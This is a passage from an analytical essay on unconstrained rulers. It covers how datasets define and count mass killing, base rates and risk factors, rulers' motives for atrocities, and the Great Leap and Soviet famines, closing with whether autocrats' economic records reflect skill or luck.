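Researchers disagree about how well personalist rulers survive mass protest. Chin and colleagues stress that such rulers face fewer uprisings and have forces that will fight for them. But they note that another researcher, Grundholm, concluded that personalist dictators are more likely than others to fall once protests begin.

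Personalist regimes are less likely than other autocracies to become democracies when they fall. The Arab uprisings of 2011 toppled four dictatorships, but only Tunisia built a working democracy, and its president suspended parliament ten years later. In Libya, Syria and Yemen, the security forces split and civil war followed.

The methods that keep a personalist ruler safe help explain these outcomes. Officers in an ordinary army can often give up power and return to their barracks, but members of a ruler's private guard may have no future without him. After the invasion of Iraq, the United States purged officers who belonged to Saddam's party and disbanded the army. This confirmed his men's fears and helped drive a Sunni insurgency. The harm from personal rule can therefore continue after the ruler has gone, even if his successors want to govern differently.

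### Whether personal rule causes the harm

Troubled countries may produce personalist rulers. Where parties are weak, the army is divided and coups are common, one man has a better chance of taking all power for himself. Such a country would probably have had slow growth and violent police under almost any ruler.

Comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of problems that never change, but new problems are harder to adjust for. Suppose tension rises between two regions. Investors take their money abroad, and the president cites the danger to justify closing parliament and putting his brother in charge of the guard. Riots follow. Personalism has risen and growth has fallen, but the tension caused both. Adjusting for earlier income removes only the part of the tension's effect that has already reached the economy. Blattman and colleagues can treat their estimates as causal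 only by assuming that no such problem remains after adjustment, and they urge caution about doing so.

They do rule out some simpler explanations. A penalty might reflect the disruption of changing leaders, since a new regime often means a new leader, or how long a leader has been in office. The results were similar after they adjusted for each.

It is even harder to show that personalism causes repression. A failed coup gives a ruler an excuse to remove his rivals, which raises his personalism score, and a reason to arrest their supporters, which raises the level of repression. The two would rise together even if neither caused the other. The eight-question index is also circular in the same way as the regime labels, because it counts the jailing and killing of officers, which is itself repression.

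Even a clear causal effect would not show how much of the harm comes from a ruler's power and how much from the danger he usually faces. Monarchies help separate the two, because kings often have great personal power but lose office much less often than other autocrats. Møller and Skaaning found that monarchies used less physical violence than party regimes, which fits the idea that fear drives much of the violence elsewhere. They offer another explanation, that subjects accept a king's authority because of tradition, so he needs less force. A ruler who took power with the help of machines would lack that tradition. But monarchies restricted freedom of assembly and association more than party regimes did, so a secure ruler may torture fewer people and still refuse to let people organize.

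## How often regimes without checks commit mass killing

Mass killing, the deliberate killing of many noncombatants, is rare enough that a few disputed cases can change the result of a comparison between regimes. Estimates of how often it happens therefore depend heavily on what researchers count as mass killing.

### Definitions and thresholds

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (2003), by the political scientist Barbara Harff, lists 37 episodes of genocide or politicide that began between 1955 and 2001. Genocide targets an ethnic, national or religious group, while politicide targets people for their political position or class. Harff requires a sustained policy intended to destroy a group in whole or in part, but no minimum number of deaths. Her definition covers the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran under Khomeini, but not the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut's Sabra and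 Shatila camps, because that massacre was brief and isolated.

Intent is hard to establish. *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) reports that the researchers who maintain Harff's list infer intent when violence against a group lasts more than six months and kills a substantial portion of its members. That rule seems to exclude Rwanda in 1994, which is on the list although the killing took about 100 days. It also leaves out attempts that outsiders stopped early. Butcher and colleagues' own list includes cases with as few as 25 deaths in a year, if the killers meant to destroy a group or make it fear for its survival.

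Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino define a mass killing as the state killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group. The deaths can be spread over more than a year, so some of their episodes last for decades, such as Haiti from 1958 to 1986. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) also uses a threshold of 1,000, but requires the deaths to occur within a year and includes killings by rebels and militias. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the project to forecast new mass killings.

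The political scientist Rudolph Rummel used the broadest category, which he called democide. It covers any intentional killing of an unarmed person by government agents carrying out official policy. He included deaths in labour camps and in famines that a government caused or ignored.

| Researchers | Who does the killing | Minimum deaths | Must the killers target a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel | Governments, including rebels who govern territory | None | No |
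| Harff | Governments, or either side in a civil war | None, but the killing must be sustained | Yes, with intent to destroy it at least in part |
| Ulfelder and Valentino | Governments | 1,000 in an episode | Yes |
| Early Warning Project | Any armed group in the same country | 1,000 in a year or less | Yes |
| Butcher and colleagues | Any organized armed force | 25 in a year | Yes, with intent to destroy or intimidate it |

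### Rummel's claim that power kills

Rummel estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1986. He later increased his total to 262 million, after raising his estimate of deaths in colonies and deciding that the Chinese government had intended the deaths in the famine of 1959–61. He adapted Acton to conclude that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely".

In a later assessment of Rummel's work, Harff called his definition clear and said it avoided disputes over whether Cambodians killed by other Cambodians were victims of genocide. But she noted that such a wide category was bound to produce higher death tolls than genocide alone. She thought his data would have been more useful if he had focused on narrower categories, such as genocide, ethnic war or state terror. In a 1996 review, she had also complained that he almost always chose death tolls close to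 the highest guesses. She later softened this criticism because nobody can collect reliable figures for the whole world and Rummel did report ranges. She also lowered her own estimate of the number killed by the Khmer Rouge, originally 1.9 million or more, after reading a CIA study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

Harff's objection to "absolutely" matters more here, because Rummel stated a tendency as if it were a law. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, but she notes that its executions number only in the hundreds. She thinks a regime's power permits mass killing but is not its root cause. The largest death tolls on Rummel's list, in the Soviet Union, China, Germany and Cambodia, came from governments trying to remake society to fit an ideology.

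Total deaths are also a poor guide to how often rulers kill, because a few regimes account for most of them. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) lists 163 episodes of mass killing from 1820 to 1998. The five largest, all in China, the Soviet Union or Germany, make up 71% of the deaths in the data.

### The base rate

*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) used an updated version of Harff's list for 162 countries from 1955 to 2004. Its sample shows 41 mass killings beginning in the 6,417 country-years when none was already under way, a rate of about 0.64% a year.

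If every year of a 20-year rule carries this same 0.64% risk, the chance of no mass killing in that time is 0.9936^20, or about 88%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 12%.

That calculation gives every country the same risk, but established democracies have almost none, and ten countries on Harff's list had more than one episode. Suppose a fifth of countries have a yearly risk of 3.2% and the rest have none. The average is still 0.64% a year, but the 20-year risk is 48% in the dangerous countries and zero in the others, so the average over 20 years falls to about 10%.

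The calculation also assumes that each year is independent of the last. But all but one of Harff's 37 episodes began during or just after a political upheaval, such as a civil war or the collapse of a regime, and upheavals often last for years. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found that governments killed 1,000 or more civilians in just under half of popular uprisings with "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing the regime. Such killings were less likely when the uprising was nonviolent. Risk may also change during a reign. *Leader Tenure, Genocide, and Politicide During Civil War* finds that leaders who had been in office longer were more likely to commit genocide or politicide during a civil war.

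Using a different definition of mass killing can double the estimate. The Early Warning Project reports that about 1.4% of countries see a new mass killing in an average year. At that rate, a country would have about a 25% chance of one over 20 years. But the rate includes killings by rebels and militias, which are not evidence about rulers. At the end of 2023, 21 mass killings were under way, the most in twenty years, and nonstate groups were responsible for ten of them, according to the project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024).

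All these rates are averages over democracies and autocracies together. The rate for unconstrained rulers should be higher if constraints make any difference.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranks Myanmar, Chad, Sudan, India and Burkina Faso highest for 2025–26. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that the assessment covered 168 countries and gave India a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, the highest of any country without a mass killing already under way.

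Most countries have a much lower risk. In the previous year's assessment, the average risk was 1.6% over two years, and only four countries were above 10%. That average is a little over half the two-year risk of about 2.8% implied by the project's historical rate of 1.4% a year.

The project's model forecasts new episodes of mass killing, so a government that has been killing people for decades can rank below one that has not started. North Korea is not in the top 30, although the project counts the killing of suspected political opponents there as a single episode that has continued since 1948. The top 12 includes India and Indonesia, which both hold competitive elections, so a high rank does not mean that a country has a powerful dictator.

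We also can't use the model to determine whether constraints protect people. Its inputs include population, infant mortality, past mass killings and bans on political parties, but no direct measure of limits on the executive. The researchers chose these inputs for their value in forecasting and warn that they may not cause mass killing. In tests on later years, about two thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were among the 30 that the model ranked highest for risk.

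### Whether limits on rulers reduce killing

Harff tried to explain why some political crises lead to mass killing and most do not. She studied 126 "state failures" that began between 1955 and 1997, meaning internal wars and regime collapses. Of these, 35 led to genocide or politicide. Six conditions, measured a year before the killing began, helped to distinguish them from the other 91:

| Risk factor | Odds ratio | Chance of genocide or politicide if this is the only factor |
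|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.50 | 9.0% |
| Earlier genocide or politicide | 3.39 | 9.0% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 | 7.0% |
| Ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 6.9% |
| Ideology that justifies persecuting some group | 2.55 | 6.9% |
| Severe upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.70 | 4.7% |

With none of these factors, the chance was 2.8%. With all six, it was 90% (margin of error 66% to 98%). An odds ratio of 3.5 means autocracy multiplies the odds by 3.5. For example, the model gives an 11% chance, or odds of about 1 to 8, for a failed state with severe past upheaval, little trade and no other risk factor. If the state is also an autocracy, the chance rises to 30%, or odds of about 3 to 7.

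The model correctly classified 26 of the 35 cases that led to mass killing and 66 of the 91 that did not. It misclassified Uganda in 1972, under Idi Amin, and Chile in 1973, after Pinochet's coup, among others. Thirty-five cases of mass killing are too few for us to conclude that autocracy matters more than, say, ideology.

Harff's result applies only to countries already in crisis. Full democracies seldom reach that point, but poor, partial democracies reach it more often than autocracies do. With an 11% chance of mass killing in each crisis, a partial democracy would be as dangerous overall as an autocracy with a 30% chance if it had about three times as many crises. Introducing elections without preventing collapse might therefore save few lives.

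"Autocracy" also combines several features that could have different effects. In *Rulers as Mass Murderers*, Gates and Aydin (2006) separated limits on an executive's decisions from the extent of political participation and the openness of competition for office, and tested all three against both Harff's and Rummel's cases. Rulers with more limits on their decisions were less likely to target civilians, while participation and open competition were not associated with mass killing. In *From Repression to Genocide*, Gates and Aydin (2008) describe a later version of the analysis and report that mass participation raised the risk. Neither finding supports the idea that voting is enough to protect civilians. A majority can elect a leader who promises to attack a minority, and someone else then needs the power to stop him.

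Executive constraints may also determine whether a strong army is dangerous. Earlier researchers had found no consistent link between military strength and genocide. In *To Kill or to Protect*, Colaresi and Carey (2008) suggest that this is because the same soldiers and police can defend the public or kill part of it, and unconstrained leaders are more likely to use them for killing. In their analysis of state failures, the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depended on how constrained the executive was, which supports this explanation.

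In *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* (1997), Krain found that political "openings", such as civil wars, predicted the start and severity of genocides and politicides better than the concentration of power did. Civil war was the most consistent predictor of when these killings began.

Krain's finding is compatible with concentrated power making mass killing more likely. Suppose a dictator rules without limits for 20 years and starts killing civilians in the fifteenth, when a rebellion breaks out. The rebellion predicts the year the killing starts, but his unlimited power does not, because it was the same in all 20 years. A parliament or an independent army command might still have stopped him. Unchecked rulers may also cause more of the civil wars in which mass killings happen. Blattman and colleagues found more civil war in countries where fewer branches of government could block a policy. If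 that link is causal, adjusting for civil war leaves out part of the harm done by unchecked power.

A crisis could cause both the removal of checks and mass killing, just as it could cause both personalist rule and slow growth. A government that fears defeat may suspend parliament and start killing for the same reason. Harff reduced this problem by measuring conditions a year before the killing began, but many crises build up for longer than that.

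### How the choice of data changes the result

Wayman and Tago (2009), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87*, compared Rummel's data with Harff's and showed that the choice of dataset can significantly change which conditions seem to predict mass killing. Rummel, unlike Harff, counts a government as a killer when it lets prisoners die in labour camps without trying to destroy any particular group.

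The link between democracy and mass killing also depends on the measure used, and is weak when researchers count episodes but very strong when they count deaths. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat sorted country-decades into four groups, from least to most democratic. We can calculate from their figures that a mass killing took place in about 19% of country-decades in each of the two least democratic groups, 22% in the next group and 8% in the most democratic. Mass killing was therefore no less frequent under partial democracy. But the most democratic group accounted for only 0.1% of all deaths.

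Income explains some of the link. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, and once Easterly and colleagues took income into account, a country's democracy score no longer predicted whether it would have a mass killing. The exception was a perfect score throughout the decade, which was associated with a likelihood about two thirds lower. Mass killing was most common at low to middle incomes, peaking at about $900 a head in 1985 dollars. Easterly and colleagues suggest that development might discourage mass killing by making people's labour more valuable, but also make it easier by giving governments better technology and organization.

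### Killing by constrained governments

Sri Lanka shows that an elected government can commit politicide at home. By mid-1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement, was close to defeating the government and refused to negotiate. In July the government let the military act as it saw fit, and death squads of soldiers and police hunted young men in the poor rural areas where the JVP had most of its support. They had destroyed the movement by January 1990. Harff estimates that the campaign killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people.

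Democracies have more often killed people who could not vote than people who could. Settler governments in Australia, Canada and the United States killed indigenous people while holding elections for the white population. Easterly and colleagues find that more democratic countries were more likely to commit massacres in the nineteenth century, largely because they were conquering colonies, but less likely to in the twentieth. Limits on a ruler may also apply in only some of the places he rules. Leopold II had absolute power in the Congo while he was a constitutional king in Belgium.

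Many datasets leave out much of this killing. Harff excludes Angola in 1961–62 because it was then a colony. The Early Warning Project excludes nearly all killing across borders because it can forecast killing within countries more reliably. Its exclusions include Russia's targeting of civilians in Ukraine, the Saudi-led coalition's killing of civilians in Yemen, and civilian deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas. Such data will record no mass killing by a government that kills only foreigners, whether or not anyone at home could have stopped the killing.

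### Unconstrained rulers who never commit mass killing

No dataset gives the share of unconstrained rulers who never commit mass killing, but Easterly and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Among countries that scored zero on a ten-point scale of democracy, their least democratic group, about 81% of country-decades had no mass killing. Over two decades, the share of regimes with no mass killing would be about 65% if the decades were independent, and closer to 81% if the same regimes did the killing in both.

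This estimate may be too high because autocracies can hide massacres and because the data omit Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Rwanda in 1994. It may be too low for individual rulers, because several may hold office in one decade, and the whole decade counts as one with mass killing if any of them commits it. Some countries that score zero have a ruling party or royal family that limits the leader.

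The share also depends on how many deaths count as a mass killing. Harff cites Uzbekistan and Saudi Arabia as examples of harsh autocracies that have not murdered people on the scale Rummel described. But Butcher and colleagues, who use a threshold of 25 deaths, include killings in Uzbekistan in 2005.

Kim's data provide a firmer minimum for leaders who came to power through revolutions, a group that might seem especially dangerous. His sample includes 85 of them, nearly all in countries that fell short of full democracy. Even if these leaders had started all 41 mass killings that began between 1955 and 2004, at least 44 of the 85 would have started none in those years.

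## Why rulers order mass killing or let people starve

To forecast what a ruler without rivals would do, we need to know why rulers commit mass killings as well as how often. A ruler who kills civilians to defeat competitors inside his own regime should stop once he has none. A ruler who kills because he believes that some class or people must disappear may carry on. One who kills to win a war against rebels has a reason to continue for as long as anyone can rebel. Rulers have also caused millions of deaths through policies they expected to make their countries rich.

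### Killing outsiders to defeat insiders

In 1994, Hutu militias in Rwanda murdered more than half a million Tutsi within a few months. They also killed Hutu politicians who favoured reform and Hutu officials who opposed the massacres. *Genocidal Consolidation* (Van der Maat, 2020) argues that this struggle among the Hutu helps explain the genocide.

Purges and massacres are both dangerous for a ruler. Officers who expect a purge may stage a coup, and people who know the government will kill them whatever they do have every reason to fight. If a ruler wanted to exterminate a group out of conviction, we might expect him to secure his own position first. Van der Maat therefore asks why so many rulers have massacred outsiders while purging their own colleagues.

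He argues that a ruler often can't attack strong rivals directly, because their supporters would unite to defend them. Violence against a group outside the regime divides those supporters. The ruler arms militias, often made up of poor young men, and lets them take the victims' property and status. Local mayors and police chiefs then have to help, resist or do nothing. Those who resist reveal their loyalties, so the militias can kill or replace them. If officials do nothing, they are no longer protecting the ruler's rivals, and he can purge them.

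In Rwanda, resistance to the genocide was strongest where the reformist faction was strong. But once extremists controlled the neighbouring districts, their militias could move in. The genocide took two weeks to reach every region that the Hutu government controlled.

To test the theory, van der Maat listed the governments that had killed at least 10,000 civilians in a year, leaving out cases where they did this only in areas with guerrilla activity. That left twelve onsets of mass killing in his data on nondemocratic countries from 1950 to 2004, including Indonesia in 1965 and Cambodia in 1975. He treated a coup, a failed coup or even a rumoured plot as a sign of elite rivalry.

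Six of the twelve onsets came in years with signs of rivalry. Only 11% of country-years had such signs, so we would expect just one or two of the onsets to fall in them if rivalry made no difference. The onset rate was 2.05% in years with signs of rivalry and 0.26% in years without.

Van der Maat also adjusted for income, population, regime and guerrilla conflict. He estimates that a typical nondemocratic country has almost no risk in a year without rivalry and a 0.6% risk in a year with it (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.5%). For a large country with active guerrillas, such as Indonesia before 1998, rivalry raises the estimate from 1% to 5.6%, but with a wide interval (0.7% to 18.4%).

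Rulers purged powerful insiders in half of the 44 country-years with this kind of killing, compared with 13% of other years. Rulers who started such killing were also less likely to die violently or go to prison within five years than similar leaders who didn't, though the comparison includes only ten rulers who started it.

The purges are weaker evidence than they look, because a ruler who began killing out of conviction would also purge colleagues who objected. Signs of rivalry before the killing are stronger evidence, but six of the twelve cases had none in the data. Van der Maat points to factional struggles in several of those six, such as Omar al-Bashir's contest with Hassan al-Turabi in Sudan. But he looked for these struggles knowing that a massacre had followed, and many years without a massacre may have had similar struggles.

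The political scientist Scott Straus offers a competing explanation for Rwanda: Hutu leaders turned to genocide in a desperate attempt to win a civil war against Tutsi rebels. Van der Maat replies that this doesn't explain why the leaders killed people in areas they firmly controlled, or why they purged other Hutu.

Even if he is right, rivalry is far from sufficient. In 286 of the 292 country-years with rivalry, no such killing began.

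### Revolutionaries and their beliefs

If rulers killed only to survive, their beliefs would matter little. Nam Kyu Kim, in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, finds that they seem to matter a lot. Mass killings began at a rate of about 2 per 100 country-years under revolutionary leaders, 0.8 under leaders who took power irregularly without a revolution, and 0.3 under leaders who took office by regular means. Revolutionaries ruled in 13% of country-years and started 17 of the 41 mass killings, or 41%. (The article's text gives 18, but 17 matches both the percentage and the appendix.)

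Some of this gap could come from the wars and upheavals that surround revolutions. After adjusting for these and other conditions, Kim still estimates a yearly risk of 1.3% under revolutionary leaders and 0.3% under others. Coup leaders and others who seized power without a revolution were not significantly more dangerous than regular leaders, so taking office by force doesn't seem to explain the gap.

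About half of the revolutionaries held an exclusionary ideology, one that justifies persecuting some group. Such ideologies are one of Harff's risk factors and include strict forms of Marxism-Leninism, rigid anticommunism and doctrines of ethnic superiority. By our calculation from Kim's model, these leaders' odds of starting a mass killing were about 7.5 times those of regular leaders. The other revolutionaries' odds were about 1.8 times those of regular leaders, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

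The risk of mass killing under revolutionary leaders was highest just after the revolution, then fell, then rose sharply again after about six years in office. Nine of the 17 killings began when the leader had been in power for ten to twenty years. Kim suggests that some revolutionaries become disappointed with the society they have built and try to revive the revolution, as Stalin did with collectivization and Mao with the Cultural Revolution. If so, a leader who has ruled mildly for years could still begin a mass killing.

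However, a long-established leader can still have rivals. When Mao began the Cultural Revolution in 1966, he had ruled for 17 years, but he was in open conflict with his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, and had recently faced an alleged coup plot. Kim adjusted for war and recent regime changes but not for coup plots, so rivalry could explain part of the later rise.

Hindsight may also affect which rulers scholars call extremists. Van der Maat asks whether communist leaders who avoided mass killing were really less radical, or whether scholars call them that because they killed fewer people. He adds that a ruler can usually choose among many policies that fit his ideology. Pol Pot, for example, took so much rice from Cambodia's Northwest, a rival's region, that people there starved.

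In *Final Solutions*, Valentino examines mass killings with at least 50,000 deaths in five years. He argues that a small group of leaders usually initiates the killing, often without active support from the wider society, to counter threats or to reach goals they care about most. Communist leaders, for example, killed peasants while taking over their land. Leaders who wanted to remove an ethnic group turned to killing, he argues, after emigration and deportation had failed.

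In *Final Solutions*, a review of the book, Stanton objects that this doesn't explain why the leaders wanted to remove the group at all. Jews threatened Germany's survival only in Hitler's imagination. He also disputes that killing was a last resort, because the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert as a way of killing them. His first objection identifies a real gap in the theory. We can predict a leader's methods from his aims, but the theory doesn't explain those aims, and a leader with different aims would not have needed the same methods.

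Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, tries to combine the two approaches. He argues that leaders who order massacres usually see them as a matter of security, and that their ideology shapes whom they see as dangerous. They come to believe that certain civilians are guilty of terrible crimes, that killing them is a duty, and that no milder policy would work. The results can be disastrous for the regime itself. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the 1930s left it very weak when Germany invaded in 1941.

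If Leader Maynard is right, a ruler might keep killing even after his real enemies are gone, because he could go on imagining others.

### Killing villagers to defeat guerrillas

Nineteen of the 31 mass killings in Van der Maat's full list were part of campaigns against guerrillas. Guerrillas are hard to find, but they depend on local people for food, shelter and recruits. Valentino writes that those people are "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (quoted in Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week*, 2012). An army that can't catch the guerrillas may therefore attack the villages that feed them. Political scientists call this strategy "draining the sea", because Mao compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in.

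Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the rebels had strong local support or posed a major military threat. This suggests that the killing was motivated more by calculation than by hatred, since hatred alone would not make it depend so closely on the rebels' strength.

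The calculation is sometimes wrong. Leader Maynard notes that when Guatemala's military regime massacred Maya communities, many Maya joined the guerrillas. But Downes points out in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* that indiscriminate violence has defeated some insurgencies, using Britain's campaign in the Boer War of 1899–1902 as his case. Britain had an elected parliament that could remove the government, so even rulers under strong constraints can act on this motive.

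Mass killing in guerrilla wars also seems largely separate from rivalry within the elite. After adjustment, van der Maat found no significant link between elite rivalry and the start of such killing, and purges were no more common during it than at other times. A ruler with a loyal court would still have a reason to kill civilians who might support a rebellion in the provinces.

### How the Great Leap became a famine

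Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make China rich, hoping to overtake Britain within 15 years, but it led to the deadliest famine in history. Party officials moved peasants into huge communes, gave them unrealistic production targets, and took many of them away from the fields to build dams and make steel in backyard furnaces.

China was so poor that it had little margin for failure. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011), a critical review of a book by the historian Frank Dikötter, cites estimates that China had the lowest income per head of any country measured in every year from 1952 to 1957. If the usual figure for the 1958 harvest is right, there was enough food for about 2,170 calories per person per day, which is adequate only if the food reaches everyone.

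Local officials who missed their targets risked punishment, so they exaggerated their harvests. In one year, according to EBSCO, the government announced 375 million tons of grain when the country had produced only about 200 million.

These reports were deadly because the state used them to decide how much grain to take from the countryside. If it demanded a quarter of the reported 375 million tons, it would take about 94 million, or 47% of the 200 million tons actually harvested. The villages would be left with 106 million tons, instead of the 150 million they would have kept if the reports had been accurate. The officials who had lied would have to collect the extra grain or admit that they had lied.

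Many officials chose to collect the grain. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* recounts that party officials beat to death people they suspected of hoarding grain, as well as people who tried to escape to the cities. Those who grew the food suffered most. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, the urban death rate rose by 260%, while the rural rate rose almost eightfold.

In July 1959, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticizing the Leap, including its exaggerated claims about grain. Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng, and began a campaign against officials with similar doubts. Van der Maat counts this as one of only four times Mao purged a rival with armed support. The purge also made honest reporting more dangerous, so Mao gained safety but got worse information, as in Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. The Leap had slowed earlier that year, but it sped up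 again after Peng's fall.

Historians disagree about how much to blame the weather for the famine. Liu Shaoqi repeated a saying he had heard from peasants in Hunan, that the famine was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Dikötter blames human decisions entirely. Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter may be right that the weather mattered little, but says Dikötter hasn't proved it. Several weather stations recorded exceptional droughts or rains between 1959 and 1961, though not enough to explain why harvests failed much more in some regions than in others. Ó Gráda puts more stress on poverty, and argues that the same policies would presumably have killed far fewer people if the average Chinese income had been twice as high.

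### Counting the dead

Before Dikötter's book, specialist demographers had estimated between 18 million and 32.5 million deaths. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million. Dikötter raises the 32.5 million estimate to at least 45 million because party archives often record more deaths than published local histories do. *Tombstone*, in the *London Review of Books*, describes his total as 10 million higher than most experts' estimates, but "not preposterous".

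Much of the disagreement is over how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumes a normal death rate of 10 per thousand a year. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, since the rate just after the revolution was probably about 25. In a country of about 650 million people, raising the normal rate from 10 to 15 per thousand would reclassify 3.25 million deaths a year as ordinary, or 13 million over four years.

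Logos' *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine* quotes Dikötter's estimate that officials and militias tortured to death or summarily killed 6% to 8% of the famine's victims, at least 2.5 million people. Ó Gráda finds Dikötter's evidence of local terror compelling but calls the number a weakly supported guess.

### What Mao knew

The biographers Jung Chang and Jon Halliday claim that Mao "knowingly" let millions starve. Dikötter doesn't go quite that far. Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's own account could instead support the conclusion that leaders in Beijing took a long time to grasp how bad the famine was.

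We can divide the deaths by the ruler's state of mind. A ruler kills by intent if he wants the victims dead. He kills through indifference if he has good reason to suspect that a policy is killing people but continues it because he cares more about something else. He kills by error if he doesn't know the policy is killing people and would stop it if he did.

The timing of the deaths makes it hard to believe that error alone explains them. China's official death rates miss many deaths, but they show roughly when people died. The rate rose from about 11 per thousand in 1957 to 12 in 1958, 15 in 1959 and 25 in 1960, then fell to 14 in 1961. If we take the 1957 rate as normal and assume that deaths in 1959 were spread evenly over the year, about 86% of the extra deaths came after Peng's letter.

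If 30 million people died, 2.5 million of them in violent killings, then about 4 million of the others died before Peng's letter and nearly 24 million after it. The 4 million deaths can reasonably be attributed to error. The later deaths are harder to classify, because Mao may have thought that Peng was exaggerating for political reasons, or that peasants really were hiding grain. But he had been warned that the figures were unreliable, and he responded by making it more dangerous to correct them. I would attribute many of the later deaths to indifference, though the evidence doesn't allow a precise division.

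### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

Stalin's collectivization produced a similar disaster a generation earlier. His government forced peasants into collective farms and then demanded more grain than they could spare. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), drawing on the historian Anne Applebaum, puts the deaths in Ukraine at about 3.9 million out of 31 million people, or one in eight. More than 90% of the dead lived in the countryside. Yang's figure of 36 million deaths in China is about one person in 18.

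The case for intent is stronger in Ukraine than in China. Stalin's government cut off trade to villages that missed their quotas and barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine, while the police arrested Ukrainian officials and intellectuals. But people also starved in Kazakhstan and parts of Russia, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin wanted to destroy Ukrainians as a nation or to break the peasants' resistance no matter how many died. Ó Gráda warns that it is tempting to treat famines as genocides, and gives Ukraine and Ireland as examples.

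### Whether incompetence has killed more people than malice

The Great Leap seems to support the claim that incompetent rulers have killed far more people than malicious ones. Van der Maat attributes roughly 8 to 12 million deaths since 1945 to mass killing outside guerrilla wars. Even the lowest of the specialists' estimates for the Great Leap, 18 million, is well above that. (He lists the Great Leap as one of his twelve onsets, but his total is too small to include most of its victims.)

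This comparison depends heavily on when it starts and on a single famine. It leaves out the 19 campaigns against guerrillas, and it begins just after the Holocaust, in which the Nazis deliberately murdered about six million Jews.

The comparison also depends on what we call incompetence. In the example with 30 million deaths, about 4 million people died from error before Peng's letter, fewer than van der Maat's total for deliberate killing. Incompetence killed far more people than deliberate killing only if we also count most of the 24 million who died later, after Mao had dismissed Peng, the minister who criticized his policy. A safer conclusion is that rulers can cause deaths on the scale of the worst genocides without wanting anyone to die.

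Lack of constraint probably made the mistake much deadlier. India, like China, was among the five poorest countries in the income figures that Ó Gráda cites for 1957, but it had elections and a fairly free press, and it suffered no comparable famine. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that such institutions prevent famines because a government that ignores hunger faces public criticism and may lose the next election. Weak governments can also fail to prevent famine, as they did in China before 1949, when famines killed millions of people. Mao's state, however, was strong enough to take grain from villages that needed it.

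Mao's fear of rivals helps to explain why he turned on Peng, and so why the famine lasted so long. But colleagues who still had some power also helped to end it. Liu Shaoqi visited his home region in Hunan in 1961, saw what had happened, and confronted Mao the following year. Mao purged him in 1966. A ruler with no rivals would have had less reason to silence Peng, but he would also have had no colleague like Liu who could make him change course.

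## Good autocrats, bad autocrats and the spread of results

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) reports that China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. The same party ruled throughout, so the change of leader seems to have made a large difference. One-man rule may work well when the right man has the job, but whether that is a reason to favor it depends on how common such men are and whether anyone can recognize them.

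According to the benevolent autocrat hypothesis, some autocrats make their countries richer because they want to do the right thing, even when nothing forces them to. In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) contrast such rulers with those who promote growth for selfish reasons, like Olson's stationary bandit. Rizio and Skali point out that if the hypothesis were true, we should want to remove the checks on rulers.

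### Why a good record may be luck

Suppose 100 equally competent rulers each govern for four years. Normal growth in every country is 2% a year, but harvests, export prices and other kinds of luck shift each year's figure, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some of the luck cancels out over four years, so the standard deviation of average growth is 2.5 points. About 16 of the 100 rulers will average more than 4.5%, and journalists may credit them with economic miracles. In their next four years, those 16 will average about 2%, like everyone else, because of what is called reversion to the mean.

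Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, ran simulations with a similar amount of luck, in which they set each leader's true effect on growth themselves. When they estimated that effect from average growth in office, the typical error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points when they ignored the growth figures and assumed that all leaders were equally good. On average, an extra point of growth in office corresponded to only 0.18 points of extra benefit from the leader.

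A ruler may also take over a country that would have grown quickly under anyone. We could subtract the country's long-run average, but the ruler's own years are part of that average. For someone like Robert Mugabe, who governed Zimbabwe for most of the period with data, subtracting it would remove about two thirds of his contribution.

### What happens when a ruler dies

Leaders often lose power during economic slumps, so Jones and Olken studied those who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths should have little to do with the economy. They found 77 of these deaths among 1,108 leaders since 1945 and had enough data to include 57 of them in their estimates.

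For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They checked whether the change was larger than that country's usual changes in growth. On average it was, and they estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the actual deaths, they found nothing unusual.

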